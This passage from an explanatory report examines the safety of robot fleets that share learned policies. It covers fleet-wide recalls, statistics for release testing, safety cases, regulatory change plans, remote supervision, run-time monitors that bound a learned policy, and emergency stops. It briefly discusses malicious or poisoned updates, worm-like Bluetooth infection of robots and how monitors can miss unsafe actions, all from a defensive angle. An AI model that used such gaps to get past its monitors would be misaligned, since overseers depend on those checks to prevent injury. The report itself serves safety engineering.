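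The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. According to Pandaily, Unitree also said its robots are designed to work offline by default, connecting to the internet only if the owner authorises it. This gives some reassurance about data leaving the robot, but very little about an attack over Bluetooth, which doesn't need the internet.

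A later flaw in the G1 could also let an infection spread over Bluetooth. Laflamme, the researcher who tested it, used only two robots in one room. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* points out that it's therefore unclear how far an infection would travel in a crowded warehouse. Unitree handled this report better and repaired a related flaw in its cloud service within about two months.

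Bluetooth's short range would have protected Robot B from an infected Robot A in another building. The manufacturer's update service is a more valuable target because it reaches both robots. An infection can also block the update that would remove it. Makris warned that an attacker could stop a Unitree robot from installing new software without its owner noticing, and the manufacturer would then need another way to repair it.

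### The robotaxi recalls

Robotaxis provide the best public record of faults that affect a whole fleet. A robotaxi recall rarely means returning the car to a workshop. Federal law requires a manufacturer to give notice of a safety defect even if it has already fixed every vehicle with a wireless update, as NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains.

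The recall in that article concerned chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions with them between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo finished updating the fleet more than four months before it filed the recall.

The construction-zone recall of July 2026 is more worrying because the incidents came in clusters. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described five cars that drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix on 19 April, eight days after another car did the same. It restricted freeway driving until it improved how the fleet learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The company blamed software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too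 much priority to avoiding other hazards. We would expect such clusters from the calculation for a shared policy, because cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same unusual layout.

Waymo updated the software in June, but the problem returned in the autumn. California barred its cars from freeways in November, and the company then stopped driving on freeways across the United States. On 19 November it filed one recall over closed freeway lanes and another over junctions where police direct traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488 and reports 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November.

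| Waymo recall filed | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers | New software, November to December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus was still signalling | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for floods on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026; final remedy unfinished at filing |
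| July 2026 | 3,871 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips; software unfinished at filing |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Moving off after losing sight of an officer who had signalled the car to stop | New software, completed 6 November 2026 |

Like Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox has issued such recalls. It recalled 270 vehicles after a collision in Las Vegas (Engadget, *Zoox issues software recall for 270 robotaxis following Las Vegas collision*, 2025). It paused driverless service, found the cause and updated every vehicle. In July 2026 it issued another software recall because smoke could confuse its cars, according to Campbell (2026) in *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*.

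None of these cases shows that one car learned a bad habit and passed it to the others. In the school-bus case, engineers changed the software and an update carried the fault to every car. Robot A's reach, by contrast, started with a robot and entered the shared policy through training. Waymo may well use recordings from its cars to develop its software, but its filings don't show whether such recordings contributed to any defect. NHTSA's form has a separate field for the cause, and Waymo gave none there in any of its four forms from May 2025 to July 2026. The recalls are therefore strong evidence of how far a shared fault can spread and how hard it can be to repair, but weak evidence about machine-to-machine learning.

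Waymo owns all its affected cars, knows what software each one runs and can restrict the whole fleet in a day without asking anyone. The manufacturer in the shelf example, by contrast, has sold Robots A and B to different companies. Switching off the shelf skill would interrupt both companies' work. Either company might object, or might have taken its robot offline.

### Repairs spread too

The best argument for sharing is that the connection that spreads a fault can also spread a repair. Brendan Schulman, head of policy at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, gave an example at a London conference in 2024. One of the company's four-legged Spot robots kept slipping on a wet floor while doing inspections for a drinks manufacturer. According to IoT World Today, the company used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until the robot could cross the floor "almost perfectly". It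 then sent the improvement to every Spot as a free update.

Other customers could get the fix for slipping before their own robots had fallen. This was machine-to-machine learning too, although people noticed the problem and arranged the training. Schulman's account is a company's description of its own success. The article includes no figures for falls before or after the update, or information about whether the new way of walking made anything worse on other floors.

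Sharing a policy also reduces the work of diagnosing faults. Ten robots with separately trained policies might have ten different faults, and engineers would have to find each one. When the robots share a fault, engineers can diagnose it once and use what they learn to repair every robot.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the manufacturer acts. If each of the 50 robots at busy shelves had a 1% chance per day of injuring someone, there would be an injury every two days on average. Switching off the skill within a day of the first injury would probably prevent nearly all the others. Leaving it on for the eight weeks that Waymo needed to correct the school-bus fault would lead to about 28 more on average. A company that can't repair a fault quickly therefore needs a way to limit the behaviour in the meantime.

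Somebody also has to notice the fault. An owner whose robot keeps falling over has a good reason to call the manufacturer. Operator A had no reason to complain, because robot A put its box on the shelf a second sooner than usual.

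## Testing and approving an update before robots receive it

No complaint had warned the manufacturer or the model supplier, so they could have prevented the injury only by finding the shorter reach before Robot B received the update. A thorough release review would start with fixed tests and simulation, then move to trials with real robots. The company would then write down why it believed the update was safe, and a person with the authority to refuse would decide whether to release it. The company would send the update to a few robots first, watch for problems, and keep the old version ready to restore.

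### Tests, simulation and trials

Regression tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. The company puts every version through the same tasks and compares the results. In ordinary software a single failed test often exposes a fault, but a robot running a learned policy can move slightly differently each time, so each task needs many repetitions. Suppose the old version succeeds 98% of the time and the new one 96%, so the new one fails twice as often. The company would need about 1,100 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

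Comparing movements can reveal a change much sooner than comparing success rates. Engineers could feed a thousand scenes from the fleet's recordings to the old and new versions and list those where the arm paths differ most. In the shelf example, shelf scenes would rank near the top, and even a reviewer who didn't know that people reach through the gap could ask why the arm now crosses it. The method covers only about the first second of movement, because after that the new version would have moved the arm elsewhere and the recording would no longer match what the cameras would see.

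Simulation can show what happens next. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, recommends generating large numbers of random simulated situations and deliberately searching for ones that make the policy fail. Kolhar tests robots at Figure AI, but he was giving a personal view and doesn't describe how Figure approves releases. He also wants developers to specify "what the policy must never do, regardless of what it discovers". A rule for the shelf robot might be that no part of the arm may enter an opening a person can reach through. The simulator can test this rule only if someone has built such an opening into it, and any errors in its physics will affect the results.

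Trials on real robots come next, preferably on robots that supplied no training data, as in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. Guidance on medical software from the US Food and Drug Administration, FDA (2024), goes further by recommending that test data generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. AgiBot's 96 robots all worked at one site, so tests on other robots of the same model reveal more about differences between machines than about differences between buildings, such as the one that caused the worker's injury in the shelf example.

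### What a clean record proves

If each run has a chance p of hurting someone, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without harm is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

AgiBot ran 120 trials of each policy. If none of them caused an injury, p, the chance of an injury per run, could therefore still be as high as 2.5%, or one in 40. No warehouse would accept a robot that dangerous, but it would have a one in 20 chance of completing the trials without hurting anyone. The small sample also makes the success rate uncertain. AgiBot reported 98.3% for packing phones, which means 118 successes in 120 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from about 94% to 99.5%.

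At AgiBot's rate of 24 runs a minute, 96 robots would need this long to gather the evidence:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed, with no harmful event | Time for 96 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 harmful run in 40 | 120 runs | 5 minutes |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 runs | 2 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 runs | 21 hours |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 runs | 9 days |
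| Fewer than 1 dangerous failure per million hours | 3 million hours | 3.6 years without a pause |

For safety functions such as a protective stop, robot safety standards use limits similar to the one in the last row. It would take years to show by testing alone that a newly trained policy meets such a limit.

Even the 21-hour test is too long for a policy that changes several times an hour. If a new version takes over every 20 to 25 minutes, as may have happened in AgiBot's experiment, each version completes only 480 to 600 runs. Even if none of those runs were harmful, the true rate could still be as high as one in about 160 to 200. If none of the experiment's 9,834 runs were harmful, the upper limit would fall to about one in 3,300, but it would apply to a mixture of versions, most of which had been replaced by the end.

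After one harmful event, the company would need about 47,000 runs, instead of 30,000, to support a claim of fewer than one harmful event in 10,000 runs. If it responds by retraining the policy, it should restart the count from zero for the new version, even if the change is small, since Robot A's reach was a small change too.

A company can avoid some of this by separating training from release. The central computer can keep training while customers' robots stay on the last approved version. Every week or month, the company would freeze one candidate and test only that. Some robots in a fenced area could run the newest versions so that training still receives fresh experience. The robots would probably perform somewhat worse, since the phone-packing policy did worse when new versions arrived too rarely, but the company's engineers would know which policy their test results applied to.

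Counting an event that is more common than an injury also helps. In the earlier illustration, the shorter reach hits a hand once in 500 runs at a busy shelf, so a company would need about 1,500 such runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an injury. If the company instead recorded whether the arm entered the gap, it would see this happen the first time the robot used the shorter reach, even with nobody nearby.

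### The written safety argument

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It sets out why the company chose its tests and what dangers they leave out, which the test results alone don't show. The main claim for the shelf robot might be that it won't injure people working in the next aisle. One supporting claim would be that its arm stays out of openings in the shelves, and the evidence would include simulations and trials at shelves with openings.

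UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies this approach to autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. The developer must produce a safety case that covers the hazards the standard lists, and an independent assessor checks it. The standard doesn't prescribe a design or a minimum number of test miles. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds in use. If the safety case includes the claim that the arm stays out of openings, a single reach into one is evidence against that claim, whether or not the arm touched anyone.

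AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers build the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. Developers first identify the hazards of the whole system and turn them into requirements for the component. For the shelf robot, "don't hit hands" would have to become something measurable, such as a minimum distance between the arm and an opening. Developers then justify their training data and method, verify the model on separate data, and show that it still meets the requirements inside the complete system. If the shelf robot's developers had considered operator B's shelves in the first step, they could have caught the shorter reach when they verified the model against the requirement.

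AMLAS suits a model that developers train, verify and do not change afterwards. When a fleet produces a new version, the hazards and requirements may stay the same, but evidence about the old weights does not carry over to the new ones. A company that updates often would have to separate the parts of the safety argument that remain valid after an update from the parts it must redo each time. Claims about protective equipment that training can't alter, such as a barrier across the gap, would remain valid.

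Both methods depend on someone identifying the right hazards and taking them seriously enough. Engineers often rank hazards by multiplying scores for how severe a failure would be, how often it would occur and how hard it would be to detect. Kolhar points out that a catastrophic failure scored 10, 1 and 1 then ranks the same as a much milder one scored 1, 1 and 10. He suggests adding a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each part of a design departed from its intended behaviour. For a shelf robot, the team might ask what would happen if the arm passed closer than intended.

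A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review harshly criticized the aircraft's safety case. The people preparing it had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A robot company could easily make the same mistake by assuming that a new version of a policy is safe because previous versions hurt nobody.

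### Approval and staged release

The person who approves an update needs more than a success rate. For the shelf update, the approver should also see the comparison of arm paths and know what kinds of site the trials covered. Ideally, the approver doesn't work for the team waiting to release the update.

However careful the approval, testing will miss some faults, so it makes sense to send the update to a few robots first. The benefit is easy to estimate:

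expected incidents = robots × incidents per robot-hour × hours until the company stops the behaviour

Suppose an update has a fault that causes one incident per 1,000 robot-hours, and the company stops it 24 hours after release. We should expect 24 incidents if 1,000 robots have the update, but only 0.48 if 20 have it.

This calculation slightly overstates the benefit of staged release, because a company can't respond to an incident that hasn't happened. With 20 robots there would be one incident every 50 hours on average, and a 62% chance of none in the first 24. A company that released the update to every robot after a day without incidents would therefore often send out the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident, the first stage would have to last about 150 hours, or just over six days. Staged release is good at catching common faults like this one but poor at catching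 rare ones, since a fault that causes one incident per 100,000 robot-hours would take the same 20 robots more than a year and a half to detect with the same probability.

The company should also choose its first robots from every kind of site. In the earlier illustration, 50 of 1,000 robots worked at shelves where people reach through the gap. If the company chose its first 20 at random, there would be a 36% chance that none of them worked at such a shelf, and it would then learn nothing about the danger from the first stage. But the people at the chosen sites would be the first to face any remaining fault, so their employer should know about the trial and could block the gap until it ends.

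During the first stage, the company should monitor what it measured in its tests. If the robots' software reported every entry into an opening, the company could detect the shorter reach during the first shift of 20 well-chosen robots. The company also needs to know which version each robot was using, because robots in a learning fleet may run different versions at the same time. The version tags in AgiBot's system would provide this information.

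If the update proves faulty, the company can roll the robots back to the earlier version, provided it has kept the old weights and checked that they still work with the robots' current hardware and other software. AgiBot's training computers save copies of the policy at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy hours of work. The paper describes using these copies only to resume training, but a company could also use them for rollback.

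After restoring the old weights, the company would also have to remove Robot A's run and similar ones from the shared store of successful movements, or relabel them as failures, before it resumed training. Otherwise, the next round of training could teach the policy the shorter reach again.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

In some industries a regulator must approve major changes to a product, which would be impractical if a new version appeared every week. American law addresses this problem for medical devices by letting a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing changes it intends to make later. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The current guidance for devices that use AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

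A plan has three parts, which agency staff explained in a webinar on the previous edition, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The last column below imagines a similar plan for the shelf robot:

| Part | What the manufacturer must set out | Possible entry for the shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and the performance it should achieve | Retrain the policy for new sizes of box, with at least 98% of placements successful |
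| Modification protocol | How it will develop, test and introduce each change, with pass marks fixed in advance | 3,000 placements at ten mock-up sites, with no part of the arm entering an opening |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how testing reduces the risks | Fewer dropped boxes, but a possible change in the arm's path near people |

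The FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The manufacturer then decides whether each change fits the plan and records its analysis in its own quality system. A change falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't describe it, if the manufacturer departs from the agreed methods or if the new version misses a pass mark. The ordinary rules then apply, which in most cases require a new submission. The plan covers only one authorised version of the device, so the manufacturer has to establish it again if it makes some other major change.

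Such plans are voluntary, and the guidance is not legally binding. But according to the FDA, the statute behind the plans lets the agency require a manufacturer to notify people if a device doesn't work as intended under the plan, and set performance requirements for the changes.

The guidance also covers "continuous learning", in which software changes the model automatically. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that a plan should state whether changes will be automatic or manual, and whether every device will receive the same change or each may adapt locally. This comes close to describing a learning fleet. As of late 2024, however, the FDA had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive, so there was no example of how the approach would work for one. The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that a provider has planned in advance.

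### Vehicle updates under UN Regulation 156

UN rules on vehicle software focus on the manufacturer's process for making updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires manufacturers to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. A government approval authority examines the system and issues a certificate with an expiry date. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, identifies ISO 24089 as the closest industry standard.

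The manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the vehicle functions it may affect and whether any of those functions have official approval. It must also confirm that the update has passed its checks and will install safely and securely. The manufacturer initially makes these judgements itself. It has to consider whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle, and if the update affects an approved system, it may need to go back to the approval authority.

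Before an update, the manufacturer must also tell the vehicle's user what the update is for and how it will change the vehicle's functions. A similar rule for robots might have prevented the injury in the shelf example. If operator B had read that the arm could now pass closer to the side of a shelf, it could have told its staff to keep their hands out of the gap. But to give that warning, the manufacturer would first have had to find the change by comparing arm paths.

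The regulation also provides a way to identify software that affects an approved system. The certification company UL gives the example of steering, which comes under UN Regulation 79. The identifier for steering software would begin with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's number for that version. UL adds that if an update fails or is interrupted, the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state. This requirement covers failed installations, not updates like Robot B's, which installed correctly but caused the robot to break somebody's fingers.

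The UN regulation covers cars, lorries, trailers and farm vehicles that allow software updates, so it doesn't apply to a robot that stacks shelves.

### Whether either model suits a learning fleet

Medical software is easier to retest than a robot. A new version of a program that looks for tumours can analyse 10,000 stored scans overnight, and its results don't affect the next scan. A robot's movements change what it sees and touches next, so every version needs fresh simulations and trials. An agreed protocol would still save the regulator time, but it wouldn't save the manufacturer much.

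Change plans are also meant to be narrow. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a 2024 FDA draft for devices of all kinds, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". But training on a fleet's experience can alter almost any movement, and nobody chooses the alterations one by one. A workable plan for robots would have to set limits that apply to every movement, such as the rule about openings. Someone must first think of the limit, and nobody at the five parties in the shelf example had. A plan that specified only "improve placement speed and success" would have allowed the shorter reach.

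The requirement to record which functions an update may affect might have helped Waymo avoid the school-bus fault by leading an engineer to check what else the new prediction software affected. If a policy is a single network, though, the record could list every function every time. A rule for fleets would also have to cover policies that run on cloud servers.

Fleets that train on pooled recordings and fleets that merge weights on a server both need a point where someone can hold back a version, and both have one. Kolhar argues that companies should verify updates where they combine them. One of the methods he names, Krum, compares the updates that robots send and keeps one that lies close to most of the others. This can keep out a malicious update whose weights look unusual. It offers little protection if many robots have learned the same shortcut without any sabotage, because the shortcut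 then looks normal.

Robots that exchange weights directly may have no single point where an update can be tested before release. Each robot would have to run the agreed tests itself, which would take a great deal of computing and couldn't include physical trials. The FDA's approach therefore seems a reasonable fit for a centrally trained fleet that releases frozen versions, provided the plan sets firm physical limits. The vehicle regulation could add reliable records and notice to operators, but neither approach would do much to control direct exchange.

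### When the update is itself a safety fix

Review delays corrections as well as faulty updates, and people can get hurt during the delay. In the earlier illustration, robots at busy shelves injured someone every two days on average. If the company spent 21 hours collecting clean runs before it sent out a correction, there would be about 0.4 more injuries on average. A first stage of 150 hours would lead to about three more.

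But a correction can be faulty too. Waymo's repair for the school-bus problem may not have fully worked, and an urgent fix probably gets less thought than a planned improvement. If a bad correction would injure 24 people before the company stopped it, as in the calculation for 1,000 robots, skipping the 21-hour test makes sense only if there is less than about a 2% chance that the test would find such a fault. Few companies could be that confident in a policy they had just retrained in a hurry.

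The company can usually restrict a dangerous behaviour while it tests the repair, as Waymo did after the flood, so it doesn't have to choose between leaving the robot dangerous and sending out an untested repair. Rolling back to the wide reach would be even faster, because that version has already passed its review. The company should test these measures beforehand, because a robot might be holding a heavy box over someone when it suddenly loses a skill.

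The objection is most convincing when no restriction works and every earlier version has the same flaw. If an attacker is taking over robots through a Bluetooth fault, for instance, 30,000 clean runs would take too long. A company could reasonably send a patch within hours if the patch changes only the communication software and leaves the policy alone. The company would still need to check that the robots start, stop and accept further updates, but it could leave most of the movement trials until afterwards.

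## Supervising and stopping robots at work

Tests and staged releases will miss rare faults, so robots still need supervision at work. Companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox share remote workers among many robots. Paying one person to watch each robot would cancel most of the savings from automation, and someone who watched a robot place boxes all day would soon stop paying attention. A company that shares workers needs a way to decide which robot gets a person's attention.

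### One person and many robots

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues studied how software could decide which robot a person should help next. Their program gives every robot a priority score at each moment and sends the next free person to the unassisted robot with the highest score. In the version that did best, robots that have fallen or got stuck normally come first, because they can do nothing until someone resets them. Robots in unfamiliar situations come next. The program finds these by running several neural networks, each trained on a different part of the data, and measuring how much their proposed actions differ. The third group is robots that another network, trained on earlier failures, predicts will get stuck soon. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.

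The researchers judge such programs by the return on human effort:

return = (M / N) · total reward / (1 + total human time)

Here M is the number of people, N is the number of robots, and each finished task earns a reward of 1. If 10 people help 100 robots finish 600 tasks and spend 199 units of time helping, the return is 0.1 × 600 / 200 = 0.3. If they need only 99 units, the return doubles to 0.6. Like the training goal in the shelf example, the formula has no separate term for injuries.

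With 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors, the method's return was up to 8.8 times higher than that of the alternatives. The supervisors were themselves trained programs, and the researchers assumed that they understood each robot's situation perfectly and could switch between robots without delay, neither of which real people can do. In a small physical test, two people helped four robot arms push cubes, and the method did only slightly better than the alternatives. The researchers suggest that people often choose arbitrarily between equally good movements, so a policy trained on their choices can appear uncertain when it doesn't need help.

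An appendix to *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) reports further simulations with 100 robots and 1 to 50 supervisors. On two walking tasks, more supervisors meant more successes, but 50 did hardly better than 25, and 10 gave the best return on effort. A single supervisor spent all its time resetting robots because they fell faster than it could pick them up.

These results don't show how many people a fleet of 1,000 would need. If robots need help independently of one another, larger fleets need fewer people per robot, because busy and quiet moments average out. For example, if each robot needs help 5% of the time, ten people would be enough for 100 robots almost 99% of the time, and about 70 people would be enough for 1,000 robots even more often. But robots that share a policy may all need help at the same moment for the same reason, and then demand no longer averages out.

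Robot B would probably have scored zero. It wasn't stuck, its policy had been trained on the shorter reach, and nothing in its history suggested it was about to fail.

### Software that predicts failures

Newer systems are designed to look further ahead. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one called Sirius-Fleet. A neural network trained on recordings of robots predicts several possible versions of what a robot's cameras will see next. One program estimates how closely these predictions resemble the moments just before past human takeovers, and another measures how much they differ from anything familiar. If either finds a problem, the system alerts a person, who watches the robot and can take control.

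Robots and people together succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on average. People had to watch everything in the first round because the system had no interventions to learn from. After that, it asked for help less often on tasks that were going well. This saves a lot of work, but the system learns what counts as dangerous from the occasions when somebody stepped in, and nobody stepped in when Robot A reached across the gap. If that run were added to the training data, the movement would look successful and familiar to the system.

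A robot may also need to choose what kind of help to request. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, published in 2026, describes a method in which a robot's policy proposes several actions, and software predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A model that handles images and text then picks the outcome that best fits the instruction. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot can ask its user to clarify, and if none of the actions would work, it can ask for retraining. The method uses past examples to set how confident the model must be before the robot acts. Robot B had a clear instruction and an action that would put the box on the shelf, so it would have had no reason to ask.

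### Remote staff for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies provide the best current figures on supervision, though these are incomplete. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one worker for about 43 cars, although some cars will be parked or charging. The workers answer specific questions that a car's software sends, rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

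Human Progress takes the ratio as evidence that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. It adds that Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, a rule that has since loosened. But the ratio means little unless we know how often the cars request help. If each request takes a minute to handle, one worker can serve 43 cars only if each car makes no more than 1.4 requests an hour. All seven companies questioned for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

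The companies also differ in what their remote staff can do. Tesla told the senator's office that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo told him that some of its American staff can prompt a stopped car to move a short distance at 2 miles an hour, but that they have never done so outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

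Human advice can be wrong too. All the companies assured the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote worker and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

Remote workers are also too slow to respond to sudden dangers. A message typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and the company's staff abroad. Even if the person responded instantly, a message and its reply would take half a second, and a robot arm moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 75 centimetres in that time. Preventing Robot B from reaching someone's hand therefore requires a safeguard on or near the robot.

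### Limits that the policy can't change

When engineers can't fully verify a complicated controller, an established solution is to add a much simpler one that they can verify, and a monitor that switches between them. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The complicated controller runs the machine as long as its actions stay within set bounds. If it is about to cross one, the monitor switches to the simple controller, which may only be able to slow the machine down and stop it.

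The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still prevent harm. It can do this by accepting a proposed action only if the robot would afterwards still be able to stop within its bounds. The distance it needs is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the arm's speed, t is the delay before braking starts and a is the deceleration. At 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the arm needs about 38 centimetres. At half the speed it needs 13. A monitor that waited until the arm entered the gap would be too late.

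In aviation, this approach is called run-time assurance. The standard ASTM F3269, first published in 2017, describes how to contain a complex aircraft function by monitoring it and switching to a trusted alternative. It doesn't apply to warehouse robots, but the method suits a learned policy because the monitor can work without information about how the policy chose its action.

Engineers could set several kinds of bounds on the shelf robot. A force limit could make an impact less severe, but it responds only after the arm has touched someone. A minimum distance from people works only if the robot can detect them, and a hand coming through from the next aisle may be hidden until the last moment. A forbidden area is more reliable here. The monitor would calculate the path of the whole arm, including the elbow, and reject any action that would take part of it into the gap. The simple controller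 could then stop the arm or, if engineers had programmed the old wide reach as a fixed movement, use that instead.

Someone still has to mark the gap as forbidden, and operator B might not think to tell the installer about it. A safer default would be to forbid every opening large enough for a hand unless the operator confirmed that nobody could reach through it. The robots would lose about a second per box at some safe shelves, which seems a reasonable delay.

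The manufacturer also has to keep the limits separate from the policy. If the same update can replace the policy's weights and move the boundary of the forbidden area, a single mistake or attacker can change both. If the policy and the monitor that enforces the limits rely on the same camera, a dirty lens can cause errors in both. The monitor should ideally run on its own hardware, have its own sensors where the danger justifies the cost, and accept changes only through a stricter procedure than the one for policy updates.

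Ando, in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, suggests a standard form for the actions that a learned model proposes. The robot's own controller would keep the final say over movement and stopping, even if the model ran in the cloud. These are four of the ten fields, with possible entries for the shelf robot:

| Field | Purpose | Possible entry for the shelf robot |
|---|---|---|
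| Constraints | States the limits to check | No part of the arm in an opening; reduced speed near people |
| Time-to-live | Stops the robot from acting on an old proposal | Discard after 500 milliseconds |
| Authority level | Says whether the action needs a person's approval | Proceed if the monitor accepts it |
| Fallback policy | Says what to do if the check fails | Use the wide reach, or stop |

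The expiry time would matter most for robots like AgiBot's 96, which receive their actions from distant servers. Without it, a robot could carry out a delayed action after someone had stepped in front of it. Ando's paper proposes the scheme but doesn't test it.

### Bounding behaviour instead of reviewing it

Reviewers can examine only a sample of what a policy might do, and each update makes some of their work out of date. A monitor checks every action, including ones that nobody imagined, and stays the same when the weights change. It is also small enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly, so they don't have to rely on testing alone, which would take years to show that a new policy rarely causes harm. The monitor also offers some protection against poisoned weights, because it checks the arm's movements regardless of what caused them.

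A company would be mistaken to stop reviewing updates, because an update can make the policy send the arm toward the gap more often, and the monitor misses a fraction of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that the policy sends the arm toward the gap once in 100 hours and the monitor misses one attempt in 10,000. The arm would then enter the gap about once in a million hours. If an update made the policy do this at every placement, 60 times an hour, the same monitor would let the arm through about once in 167 hours, or about once a week of continuous operation.

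The company should therefore track how often the monitor intervenes and withdraw an update that sharply increases the number of interventions. Frequent interventions are also risky because an operator whose robots keep slowing down will want the monitor's limits widened.

A robot can also cause harm without exceeding any physical limit, and this is harder to prevent. For example, a household robot might carry a hot pan slowly across a kitchen and set it down gently where a small child can reach it. Its speed, force and distance from people would all be acceptable. The danger depends on what the robot is carrying, who lives in the home and what the child may do next. Ando calls this a question of semantic safety and acknowledges that existing robot standards and AI risk frameworks don't solve it by themselves.

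One proposed remedy is to have another model assess the likely result of an action before the robot acts. The outcome descriptions in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* could be used for this, although the method uses them to choose actions that fit the task. Such a model might well detect the danger of a hot pan near a child. But it is also a large learned system that may miss the same dangers as the policy, so it lacks the simple monitor's main advantage.

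Requiring a person's approval for certain tasks is more dependable, as long as there are few of them. People who have to approve every cup and plate will soon press "yes" without looking. Sometimes developers can also define the danger by something a simple sensor can measure. For example, a robot could refuse to put down anything hotter than 50°C except on a surface that the parents have marked as out of reach. This rule would prevent the accident with the pan, but it wouldn't stop the robot from leaving a bottle of bleach within reach.

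Physical limits don't remove the need for release review, but they let reviewers leave many questions about speed and forbidden areas to the monitor. Reviewers should concentrate on where the robot leaves things, whom it obeys and which tasks it should refuse.

### Stopping one robot

People near a robot also need a way to stop it. Under the international standard ISO 13850, an emergency stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. Under the standard, the button supplements other protection, since somebody has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. In the shelf example, the worker's hand was already in the gap when the arm arrived, and the button might have been in the other aisle.

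A related standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three ways to stop:

| Stop category | What the control system does | Effect on the shelf robot's arm | Effect on a walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | The brakes hold the arm, but the gripper may drop its box | It falls, unless something supports it |
| 1 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop, then cuts the power | The arm slows down before the brakes take over | It can crouch or sit down first |
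| 2 | Brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on | The motors hold the arm still | It stands still and keeps balancing |

ISO 13850 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. Either can work well for most fixed arms. But if an arm has trapped someone's fingers, stopping it may keep them trapped, so people nearby also need a way to move the arm by hand or reverse it safely.

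A walking robot is much harder to stop safely because it uses its motors to stay upright. If a 60-kilogram humanoid loses power while standing and its centre of mass drops by 80 centimetres, the fall releases about 470 joules, as much as a 30-kilogram box dropped from 1.6 metres. The robot may fall on someone who pressed the emergency stop button because it was too close.

A category 1 stop avoids the fall if the robot has time to sit down, but this takes perhaps a second or two, and its limbs are still moving during that time. It also relies on the balance software, which may be what has gone wrong. A category 2 stop leaves the power on, which keeps the robot upright but also able to move. There may be no single safe response, and an international standard for robots that balance actively is still in draft. Until there is an agreed solution, the surest protection is to keep people farther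 away than the robot can fall.

### Stopping a site

A warehouse with 50 mobile robots can't rely on people to catch the right one and press its stop button. It may need wireless stop buttons that staff carry, or fixed buttons that stop every robot in an area. ISO 13850 uses the term "span of control" for the machinery that a button stops, and people have to be able to tell what that is. If the warehouse uses robots from two manufacturers, a large red button that stops only one make could be worse than no button, because people might think it stops both.

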